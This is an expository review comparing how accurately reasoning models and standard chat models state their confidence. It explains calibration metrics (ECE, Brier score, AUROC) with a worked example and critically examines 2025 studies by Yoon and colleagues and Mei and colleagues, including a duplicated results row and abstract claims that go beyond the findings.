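# Stated confidence in reasoning models compared with standard chat models

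## What stated confidence is and how it is scored

Stated confidence is the probability or phrase a language model writes to indicate how likely its answer is to be correct. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia and its confidence might answer "Canberra, 95%". The number is useful if answers given with 95% confidence are right about 95 times in 100. A hospital or a software firm can then act on the high-confidence answers and pass the others to a person or a stronger model.

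Researchers have tested language models against this standard since at least 2022, starting with base models and ordinary chat models. Later studies tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported that these models state their confidence more accurately than chat models do. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that they are typically overconfident. To weigh these findings, readers need to know which kinds of model the studies used and what their scores measure.

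### Chat models, reasoning models and hybrids

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training on a large body of text yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by fine-tuning it on instructions paired with good replies, then usually applying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. A chat model will write out intermediate steps if the prompt asks for them (chain-of-thought prompting), but its developers have not trained it to reason at length before every answer.

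A reasoning model has had that training, and the text it writes before its final answer is called the thinking trace. According to Yoon and colleagues, this trace differs from a chat model's step-by-step answer in more than length. It shows slow thinking, meaning non-linear behaviour such as trying alternatives, checking a result and backtracking, and it contains many phrases like "I think" and "maybe" that chat models rarely produce.

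Developers have two main ways of producing this behaviour. One is reasoning RL, reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers to checkable problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the training program samples 16 outputs from the model. A fixed rule rewards an output for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the prescribed tags. An output with reward $r_i$ then receives the score

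$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

and the program adjusts the model so that outputs with a positive score become more probable and outputs with a negative score less so. DeepSeek applied this directly to a base model, without showing it any examples of good reasoning. Over the course of training the traces of the resulting model, R1-Zero, grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens and came to include re-checking and alternative approaches. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model that DeepSeek released as R1 went through further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

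R1-Zero's reward does not depend on confidence. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model would state 60% or 99% confidence in it, so any gain in the accuracy of stated confidence would have to be a side effect of learning to solve problems.

The other way is distillation, which fine-tunes a model on thinking traces from a stronger reasoning model. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists versions built on Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and one built on Llama 3.1; the Qwen versions were trained on about 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had curated with R1. The distillation process included no reinforcement learning, but the models learned to reproduce the traces of a model that had been trained with it.

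Hybrid models complicate the comparison between reasoning and chat models because users can turn their thinking off. The best-known open example is Alibaba's Qwen3. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest models first learn to think through fine-tuning on long traces, followed by reasoning RL on 3,995 checkable problems. They learn to answer directly only after that. The smaller models learn both modes through distillation from the large ones. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when a user turns thinking off, the software places an empty thinking block at the start of the reply, and the model has learned to answer straight after it. Users can also set a thinking budget, which caps the number of tokens in the trace. Among commercial systems, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined direct answers with an optional "Extended Thinking" mode, according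 to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model*.

Hybrids are useful for research because both modes run on the same weights, so different weights cannot explain a difference between them. But the control is imperfect, because a large Qwen3 model with its thinking switched off has still been through reasoning RL, which an ordinary chat model has not.

A product name is a poor guide to whether a model behaves like a reasoning model or a chat model. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) examined Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has a single mode and a name that suggests a chat model. On AIME 2024, the model wrote more than 9,000 tokens per answer, and adding the command that switches off thinking in hybrid models hardly shortened its answers.

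### Asking for confidence

Mei and colleagues' most basic prompt asks for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. Yoon and colleagues had the model choose one of ten bins, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Other researchers let the model answer first and ask about confidence in a second turn. These choices of wording, scale, order and number of turns are called elicitation, and most papers call the result verbalized confidence.

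When a model states 95% confidence, it generates that number as text, like the rest of its reply. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such numbers may partly reflect the prompt's framing or the model's habit of following instructions, rather than any underlying uncertainty. Since the model also computes a probability for every token, why rely on the number it states?

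Researchers use stated confidence mainly because companies that sell models through an interface often withhold the token probabilities. Mei and colleagues noted that these probabilities were generally unavailable for the leading closed reasoning models in 2025, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe access as still often restricted in 2026. Researchers can get stated confidence from any model that outputs text, so they can put the same question to a closed model and an open one.

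Another problem is that token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. If a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may get a low probability even though the claim itself is close to certain. A third method, which avoids both problems, is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. It needs no access to the model's internals, but five samples take five times as much computation as one.

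### Calibration, discrimination and the three scores

Stated confidence can be good or bad in two separate respects. Calibration is the agreement between the confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

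If a model is well calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A model that gives 51% confidence to every correct answer and 50% to every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

A reliability diagram shows calibration visually. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and plots one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a reader can't tell whether a point far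 off the diagonal represents three answers or three hundred. Careful researchers include a histogram of the bin counts next to it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ has accuracy $\text{acc}(B_m)$ and average confidence $\text{conf}(B_m)$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

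Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. Lower is better. Some papers also report the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin. Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Subtracting accuracy from average confidence gives a signed gap, which is positive when the model is overconfident overall. ECE also depends on how the bins are drawn. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts an equal number of predictions in each bin. ECE values from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

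The Brier score needs no bins. With $p_i$ for the stated confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is again better. The score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating an honest probability gives the best expected score. If the true chance of being correct is $q$, the expected score for stating $p$ is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is lowest when $p = q$. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a better score does not by itself show which of the two has improved.

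AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong answers,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr).$$

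An AUROC of 1 means that stated confidence perfectly separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and 0.5 means that it does not separate them at all. AUROC does not depend on the absolute level of confidence, so a very overconfident model can still score well.

### A worked example

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 test questions correctly. Model A states 95% confidence every time. All its answers fall into one bin, with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.70, so its ECE is 0.25. Its Brier score is 0.2725, the average of (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 for each of the 70 correct answers and 0.95² = 0.9025 for each of the 30 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of a correct and a wrong answer is a tie.

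Model B states 95% confidence on 60 questions and gets 57 of them right. On the other 40 it states 65% and gets 13 right. The first bin is perfectly calibrated, since 57 out of 60 is 95%. In the second, accuracy is 32.5%, which is 0.325 below the stated confidence. Because that bin holds 40% of the answers, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.13. The Brier score is 0.1585. For the AUROC, there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,539 of them, and the two are equal in 522. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,539 + 261) / 2,100 = 0.857.

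On a reliability diagram, Model A is a single point well below the diagonal. Model B has one point on the diagonal and one far below it, so it is overconfident too. A user who has seen these results can easily correct for this by reading B's "65%" as "about a third", which brings the ECE to zero and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Reading Model A's "95%" as "70%" also brings its ECE to zero, but the user still can't tell which 30 answers are wrong.

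Now give Model A an easier test, on which it gets 90 questions right while still stating 95% each time.

| | Correct out of 100 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 70 | 0.13 | 0.1585 | 0.857 |
| Model A, easier test | 90 | 0.05 | 0.0925 | 0.5 |

Model A's ECE falls to 0.05, well below Model B's, and its Brier score also falls. Its confidence is exactly as uninformative as before, but only the AUROC shows this. Reasoning models tend to answer more questions correctly than chat models on hard tests, so a lower ECE alone is weak evidence that their confidence is more informative.

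GPT-4 has behaved much like Model A in practice. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave it a set of school mathematics problems and told it to work step by step. It answered 93.6% of them correctly and stated 100% confidence in every answer. The ECE was 0.064, close to the ideal of zero, but the stated confidence was useless for finding the mistakes because it was the same for right and wrong answers.

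### What researchers believed before reasoning models

The earlier evidence comes largely from four papers published in 2022 and 2023. Their results are for base models and chat models that newer systems have replaced.

Lin and colleagues introduced the idea of verbalized probability. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, pairing each of GPT-3's own answers with its actual success rate on that type of question. On different kinds of questions, such as naming any prime number below 208, stated confidence did better than the token probability of the answer, with a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.374. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did worse, at 0.155 against 0.104. The results showed that a model could learn to state a useful confidence, but it needed special training and was tested only on arithmetic.

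Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, measured confidence from token probabilities rather than asking models to state it. They found that large base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options are labeled with letters, and that calibration improves with model size. Models trained with RLHF looked miscalibrated, but rescaling their probabilities with a single constant corrected much of this on several tests. The study left open whether a chat model's stated confidence might be a better guide to its accuracy than its token probabilities.

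*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for several widely used chat models. The closed models did not provide access to their token probabilities, so the paper estimated them from ten sampled answers per question. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, against 0.078 for the estimated probabilities. For ChatGPT, the figures were 0.068 and 0.140. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each helped further in some cases, and on science exam questions it cut ChatGPT's ECE from 0.234 to 0.065. However, Claude 1 did worse with stated confidence on the science questions, and GPT-4's ECE with a single guess was 0.350 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

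Xiong and colleagues reported worse results on eight datasets, ranging from arithmetic to law. The chat models mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, much as people do in conversation. With a plain prompt, average ECE ranged from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4. Average AUROC ranged from 0.513 to 0.627, so even GPT-4's confidence was only modestly better than chance at picking out errors. Measuring agreement between repeated answers worked much better on some tasks. On school mathematics problems, doing this with five samples from GPT-3.5 raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927.

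The two 2023 papers conflict less than their tone suggests. Tian and colleagues mainly asked whether stated confidence beats the model's own probabilities, and it often did. Xiong and colleagues held it to an absolute standard, which it failed. Both also tested chain-of-thought prompting, which is directly relevant to reasoning models. Tian and colleagues concluded that it did not improve the calibration of stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues did find lower calibration error, but they attributed it to better answers, since confidence stayed between 80% and 100% while accuracy rose and narrowed the gap. Both papers used chat models that wrote out steps on request, and neither could test a model trained to check its work and backtrack before answering.

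## The case that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately

In May 2025, Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same families on six datasets. They reported that the reasoning model did better on every calibration score in 33 of the 36 comparisons. This result is relative, since a reasoning model can be better calibrated than a chat model and still be badly overconfident.

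### How the comparison worked

The researchers compared each reasoning model to a chat model from the same family, which keeps model size and much of the training the same. All the models have about 32 billion parameters. Three of the reasoning models (DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen, Alibaba's QwQ and Skywork's OR1-Preview) were compared to the chat model Qwen2.5-Instruct. The researchers also compared GLM-Z1 to GLM-4, EXAONE-Deep to EXAONE-3.5-Instruct, and Qwen3 with thinking turned on to Qwen3 with thinking turned off.

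Half of the 36 comparisons therefore involve Qwen2.5-Instruct. If that model states its confidence badly on some dataset, three reasoning models look better by comparison, so the 36 results are not independent. Several members of the team work at LG AI Research, which develops the EXAONE models, but there is little sign of favouritism. EXAONE-Deep shows the smallest improvement in ECE of the six reasoning models on both factual datasets.

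Every model received the same prompt, which told it to solve the question step by step, then assess its confidence by going back over its thinking, and finally choose one of the ten labelled bins. Each bin counts as its midpoint, so "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0) means 95%, the highest confidence a model could state. The models always generated the most probable next token, which removes randomness from the results. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

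R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely carried out the second step, so the researchers let them finish thinking, added a sentence beginning "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process" and had them continue. The chat models got no similar prompt in the main comparison. The reasoning models kept their lead when the researchers gave the chat models a separate second turn to assess their confidence.

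### Factual questions, where thinking hardly helps accuracy

Higher accuracy alone can lower ECE, so Yoon and colleagues included two datasets on which thinking does little for accuracy, because answering depends on whether the model remembers a fact. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and NonambigQA is a subset of NQ-Open restricted to questions with a single clear reading. When asked which country has the Order of the Elephant as its highest order, R1-Distill-Qwen first thought of Denmark, then considered Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway before returning to Denmark. The thinking didn't change the answer, but it could still inform the model's estimate of how likely Denmark was to be right.

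The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each dataset. These are the results for one pair from each of three families:

| Model | Type | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | chat | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | reasoning | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
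| GLM-4 | chat | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | reasoning | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | chat | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | reasoning | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.763 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.743 |

On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, R1-Distill-Qwen answered only nine more correctly than Qwen2.5-Instruct, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.087 lower. The nine extra correct answers can account for about 0.009 of the difference. The rest must come from the confidence the model stated and how it distributed that confidence over right and wrong answers.

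The reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in all 12 comparisons on the two factual datasets. In five of these, the reasoning model was less accurate. In the clearest example, GLM-Z1's accuracy on NonambigQA was seven percentage points lower than GLM-4's, but its ECE was lower and its AUROC much higher. Lower accuracy normally worsens an overconfident model's ECE, so these five cases are the best evidence in the paper that better stated confidence does not come only from better answers. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) similarly reports that a DeepSeek model stated its confidence better after being forced to think at length, even on simple factual questions.

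The gains vary widely. On TriviaQA, AUROC rose by 0.102 for the GLM pair, though GLM-4 started at a low 0.675. For R1-Distill-Qwen, it rose by 0.013. To test how much these figures vary by chance, the researchers drew five new samples of 1,000 questions from each factual dataset and compared R1-Distill-Qwen with Qwen2.5-Instruct again. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an average ECE of 0.051, against 0.100 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, with standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.017. The gap is smaller than in the main results but still clear. Average AUROC was 0.789 for R1-Distill-Qwen and 0.774 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, with standard deviations of about 0.02, so the difference could easily be chance. On NonambigQA, the AUROC advantage was 0.018, a little under two standard deviations.

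R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC advantage over Qwen2.5-Instruct disappeared when the researchers ran the reasoning model five times with its recommended setting, which adds some randomness to the choice of tokens. Its AUROC fell to 0.767 on TriviaQA and 0.716 on NonambigQA, just under the chat model's 0.769 and 0.720. Its ECE stayed well below the chat model's on both datasets. For these two models, the paper gives good evidence that the reasoning model is better calibrated, but little evidence that its stated confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

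### How the stated values differ

More than 80% of Qwen2.5-Instruct's TriviaQA answers fell in the 85% or 95% confidence bin. Xiong and colleagues had found the same pattern in older chat models. R1-Distill-Qwen's stated confidence covered a wider range, and where it was above 60%, it was close to the share of answers that were correct.

When R1-Distill-Qwen labels its answer to a trivia question "Likely", the answer is right about two-thirds of the time, so a user can take the label at face value. A user of Qwen2.5-Instruct first has to find out how far its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy. The two confidence values it gives most often do help separate right answers from wrong ones, since its AUROC on TriviaQA is 0.769, but they are too high.

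Yoon and colleagues attribute reasoning models' wider range of stated confidence to slow thinking. They support this by cutting reasoning traces short, editing them, and giving chat models examples of slow thinking to imitate.

### Harder questions and the exceptions

The other four datasets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two difficult multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, the second of which covers 285 graduate disciplines. The reasoning models also usually give better answers on these tests, which makes differences in confidence harder to interpret. On the SuperGPQA mathematics questions, for example, EXAONE-Deep solved 57.1% and EXAONE-3.5-Instruct solved 34.3%. The tests are mainly useful for checking whether the results on factual questions carry over to the kind of problem that reasoning models are built for.

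Reasoning models mostly state their confidence more accurately than chat models. On the non-mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.039, compared with 0.230 for Qwen2.5-Instruct. The reasoning model had the better Brier score in all 24 comparisons on the multiple-choice tests. The researchers name three cases in which the chat model had the higher AUROC: GLM-4 on both mathematics sets, and EXAONE-3.5-Instruct on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA. The full results in the appendix also show that R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly worse ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct on MMLU-Pro mathematics, an exception the paper's discussion does not mention.

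| Dataset | Model | Type | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA, mathematics | GLM-4 | chat | 0.609 | 0.208 | 0.256 | 0.681 |
| | GLM-Z1 | reasoning | 0.669 | 0.112 | 0.216 | 0.633 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | GLM-4 | chat | 0.802 | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.794 |
| | GLM-Z1 | reasoning | 0.861 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.783 |
| SuperGPQA, other subjects | EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | chat | 0.238 | 0.494 | 0.441 | 0.567 |
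| | EXAONE-Deep | reasoning | 0.309 | 0.396 | 0.385 | 0.542 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Instruct | chat | 0.669 | 0.094 | 0.170 | 0.806 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen | reasoning | 0.785 | 0.105 | 0.121 | 0.842 |

The reasoning model does better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 32 of 36 comparisons, one fewer than the paper reports. The counts probably differ because the main text gives only the Brier score and AUROC for the multiple-choice tests and leaves ECE to the appendix. On those two scores, the count is 33.

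Yoon and colleagues think the chat models' AUROC wins are undeserved because the answer options can reveal a model's mistakes. Suppose a model calculates 12, but 12 is not among the options. According to the researchers, a chat model then picks the nearest option and lowers its confidence from 95% to 85%. The two values separate right answers from wrong ones quite well, although the model is overconfident at both.

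The first half of this explanation is plausible. All three AUROC exceptions occur on multiple-choice tests, and two of them on mathematics, where a model can most easily compute a result and look for it among the options. A reasoning model that doesn't find its result there can go back and look for its error, so its remaining mistakes may be ones that the options do not expose, which would make them harder to spot. But a clue from the options is still real information about whether the answer is correct. Users would benefit from it only on multiple-choice questions.

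The second half, that chat models gain from relying on just two bins, does not fit the published scores. Take GLM-4 on SuperGPQA mathematics, where 39.1% of its answers were wrong. If it had stated only 85% or 95%, each wrong answer would have added at least 0.85² = 0.7225 to the sum behind the Brier score. Even with every wrong answer at 85% and every correct one at 95%, the Brier score would have been

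$$0.391 \times 0.85^2 + 0.609 \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.284.$$

The published score of 0.256 is below that minimum, so GLM-4 must have stated less than 85% confidence in a good number of its answers. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.145 for GLM-4 on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where the published score is 0.131, and 0.551 for EXAONE-3.5-Instruct on SuperGPQA, where the published score is 0.441. The two-bin pattern may describe many of the chat models' answers in these three cases but cannot describe all of them.

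Nor does using few bins raise AUROC in general. Suppose a model has a lower bin with $c_1$ correct and $w_1$ wrong answers, and a higher bin with $c_2$ correct and $w_2$ wrong. If the model stated the same value for both groups, every pair made up of one answer from each would become a tie, and AUROC would change by

$$\frac{c_1 w_2 - c_2 w_1}{2\,n_+ n_-}.$$

This is negative whenever the higher bin has the larger share of correct answers, so merging the bins lowers AUROC in those cases. The researchers also attribute R1-Distill-Qwen's lower AUROC in the runs with random sampling to the wider range of values. If that is right, some of the model's finer distinctions are noise.

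They also point out that GLM-4 and EXAONE-3.5-Instruct still had worse Brier scores in the three exceptions. This argument is weak on MMLU-Pro mathematics, because a Brier score also improves with accuracy. A model that always stated its own accuracy $a$ as its confidence would score $a(1-a)$, which is 0.159 for GLM-4 and 0.120 for GLM-Z1. Both models did better than that by similar amounts (0.028 and 0.025), so GLM-Z1's higher accuracy can explain its whole advantage. The argument is stronger on the two SuperGPQA sets, where differences in accuracy explain less than half of the gap in one and none of it in the other.

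The exceptions should count as real results, though small ones. GLM-4 leads by 0.048 in AUROC on SuperGPQA mathematics. The other two leads are 0.011 and 0.025, about as large as the chance variation the researchers measured for AUROC on the factual datasets. Some of the reasoning models' AUROC leads are no larger.

### The repeated row and the Qwen3 comparison

The Qwen3 comparison is stronger evidence than the other pairs because it uses the same weights with thinking on and off. Yoon and colleagues report that turning thinking on lowered its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.207 to 0.063 and raised its AUROC from 0.650 to 0.807. They conclude that the advantage comes mainly from the thinking and much less from fixed properties of the model.

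In the second set of figures, from the May 2025 preprint, the row for Qwen3 with thinking on is identical to the row for QwQ, a different model. Accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC agree to three decimal places on all six datasets. The match appears in both main tables and in the full results in the appendix, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other.

The appendix offers a way to check the Qwen3 result on the factual datasets. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed the models the verbal labels without the probabilities, and here Qwen3 has figures of its own:

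| Qwen3, verbal labels only | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, thinking off | 0.717 | 0.169 | 0.213 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, thinking on | 0.742 | 0.079 | 0.147 | 0.778 |
| NonambigQA, thinking off | 0.510 | 0.370 | 0.376 | 0.600 |
| NonambigQA, thinking on | 0.516 | 0.246 | 0.271 | 0.710 |

Thinking improves all three scores on both datasets and barely changes accuracy on NonambigQA. The copying error therefore does not invalidate the finding for factual questions. The paper has no such second run for the four multiple-choice sets, so it is unclear whether Qwen3 improves there.

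The separate run also weakly suggests that the disputed row belongs to QwQ, which would mean the Qwen3 results are missing. Qwen3's accuracy on TriviaQA with thinking on was 0.742 both with verbal labels and in another experiment with plain numbers, but the accuracy in the disputed row is 0.768. That difference of 0.026 is larger than the change for any other model between these experiments, which was at most 0.021.

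Whichever row is wrong, the main tables contain results for five reasoning models, not six. Without the repeated row, the reasoning model does better on all three scores in 26 of 30 comparisons (87%), compared with the published 33 of 36 (92%). The general pattern still holds, because none of the exceptions involved QwQ or Qwen3.

The abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings keeps the count of 33 out of 36 but states the causal claim more strongly than the preprint's abstract. In the proceedings version, Yoon and colleagues describe their experiments with chat models as "fully isolating slow thinking as the source of the calibration gains". In the preprint, the causal claim rested partly on the Qwen3 comparison, which depends on the doubtful row for the harder tests.

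### What the researchers concede

Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models still tend to state high confidence. R1-Distill-Qwen rarely states less than 55%, even though five of the scale's bins are for answers that are more likely wrong than right. This does limited harm on TriviaQA because the model gets most questions right. But it gets about half the questions wrong on NonambigQA, where its ECE rises from 0.042 to 0.195.

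A rough calculation suggests that both models' stated confidence fell much less than their accuracy on harder questions. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, R1-Distill-Qwen's average confidence fell from about 77% on TriviaQA to 69% on NonambigQA, while its accuracy fell by 24 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Instruct's confidence fell from about 85% to 81%, while its accuracy fell by 20 points. The reasoning model adjusted more than the chat model, but its confidence still fell only about a third as much as its accuracy.

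The main results also cover only one model size. In a smaller check on NonambigQA, the reasoning models' advantage in Brier score grew with model size, which the researchers consider encouraging for more capable systems.

Reasoning models can be better calibrated than chat models and still be poorly calibrated, and this is clearest on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA. Every reasoning model had a better ECE and Brier score there than its chat counterpart, but the reasoning models' ECE still ranged from 0.186 to 0.396. Their highest AUROC was 0.593, so even the best of them was only slightly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

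## The case that reasoning models remain overconfident

In June 2025, a month after the preprint by Yoon and colleagues, Mei and colleagues at Princeton University reported that reasoning models are typically overconfident. They measured this overconfidence against perfect calibration, not against chat models.

### Four models and five datasets

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o3-mini, all released between December 2024 and February 2025. They accessed the models through the developers' APIs. They tested the full R1 model, whereas Yoon and colleagues used a smaller distilled version.

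Each model answered questions from five datasets under four prompts. One prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence. The others told the model to work step by step, to give a confidence for every step, or to list five guesses with a confidence for each before giving a final answer. The choice of prompt made little difference to the scores, and the main results average over all four.

Mei and colleagues report accuracy, expected calibration error and maximum calibration error. Every model gave a usable answer to more than 97% of the questions, so missing answers can't explain much of the results. The paper can show whether stated confidence was too high, but it reports no Brier scores or AUROC and doesn't measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

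The paper presents ECE by model and dataset in charts, and its text gives mostly rankings:

| Dataset | Released | Questions | Accuracy | Calibration | Best-calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 2018 | school science | above 90% | good | Claude |
| MMLU, five subjects | 2020 | algebra, accounting, medicine, international law, sociology | above 90% | good | Claude |
| StrategyQA | 2021 | true-or-false questions that need unstated steps | 10 to 20 points lower | poor | DeepSeek-R1 |
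| GPQA | 2023 | graduate-level science | 10 to 20 points lower | poor | DeepSeek-R1 |
| SimpleQA | 2024 | short factual questions | below 40% | poor | Claude |

The good results on ARC-Challenge and MMLU are weak evidence of good calibration because, as the researchers point out, such high accuracy hides overconfidence.

SimpleQA leaves far more room for error. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy:

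$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \bigl|\,\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}\,\bigr|.$$

A model that averaged 85% confidence on SimpleQA would therefore have an ECE of at least 0.45, no matter how its confidence varied across questions.

In their introduction, Mei and colleagues describe reasoning models as well calibrated on knowledge retrieval and poorly calibrated on tasks that need expertise. But the models were also badly calibrated on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts. Task difficulty fits the results better, since calibration error rose as accuracy fell.

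### High confidence in wrong answers

On StrategyQA, GPQA and SimpleQA, the models typically stated more than 85% confidence, in multiples of five, and often did so when they were wrong. In one example from the appendix, a GPQA chemistry question whose correct option was D, o3-mini chose C with 95% confidence, while Claude and R1 chose A with 90% and 95%. Claude and R1 both reasoned that "hexahydro" in the starting compound's name must also appear in the product's name, but the correct option has "tetrahydro" instead.

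A SimpleQA question asked when a Pakistani minister, Khusro Bakhtiar, announced that the government was considering a business council with China. The correct answer is June 2019:

| Model | Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | December 2018 | 95% |
| o3-mini | June 2016 | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2019 | 40% |

R1 wrote that official records confirmed the occasion was a committee meeting in December 2018. It also said the minister's term ended in April 2019, which would rule out the correct date. Claude reasoned from the project's general timeline and stated a level of confidence appropriate for a guess. The researchers picked these examples, so they illustrate overconfidence but don't measure how common it is.

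Mei and colleagues claim more in their preprint's abstract than their results support. They write that confidence is often above 85% "particularly for incorrect responses", which could mean that the models were more confident when wrong than when right. That would put AUROC below 0.5, but they don't report AUROC. In the body of the paper, they make the weaker claim that confidence often exceeds 85% even when the answer is wrong. In the peer-reviewed version of March 2026, they dropped the quoted phrase from the abstract and added that the benchmarks focus on knowledge-intensive tasks.

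### Differences between the models

Claude clearly had the lowest calibration error overall, followed by R1, although R1 did better than Claude on StrategyQA and GPQA. Gemini and o3-mini had the highest errors, which were almost equal. In the 2026 version, o3-mini is listed as the least calibrated model in the main text, but Gemini is in an appendix, so it is safest to treat them as tied.

The models were also overconfident at different points on the scale. Gemini and o3-mini stated 85% to 100% confidence in most of their answers, but their accuracy on those answers was far lower. R1 stated 70% to 80% confidence in many of its answers, with a large gap between confidence and accuracy in that range. Claude's gaps were smaller and appeared mainly around 60% and 80%.

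Accuracy does not explain this ranking well. R1 was better calibrated than Gemini, though their average accuracy differed by only 0.6 percentage points. Claude was about two points more accurate than R1, and the researchers found that it stayed fairly well calibrated even where its accuracy was low. Claude is an important exception to the paper's headline, and it suggests that the way developers were building these systems in early 2025 did not inevitably lead to severe overconfidence.

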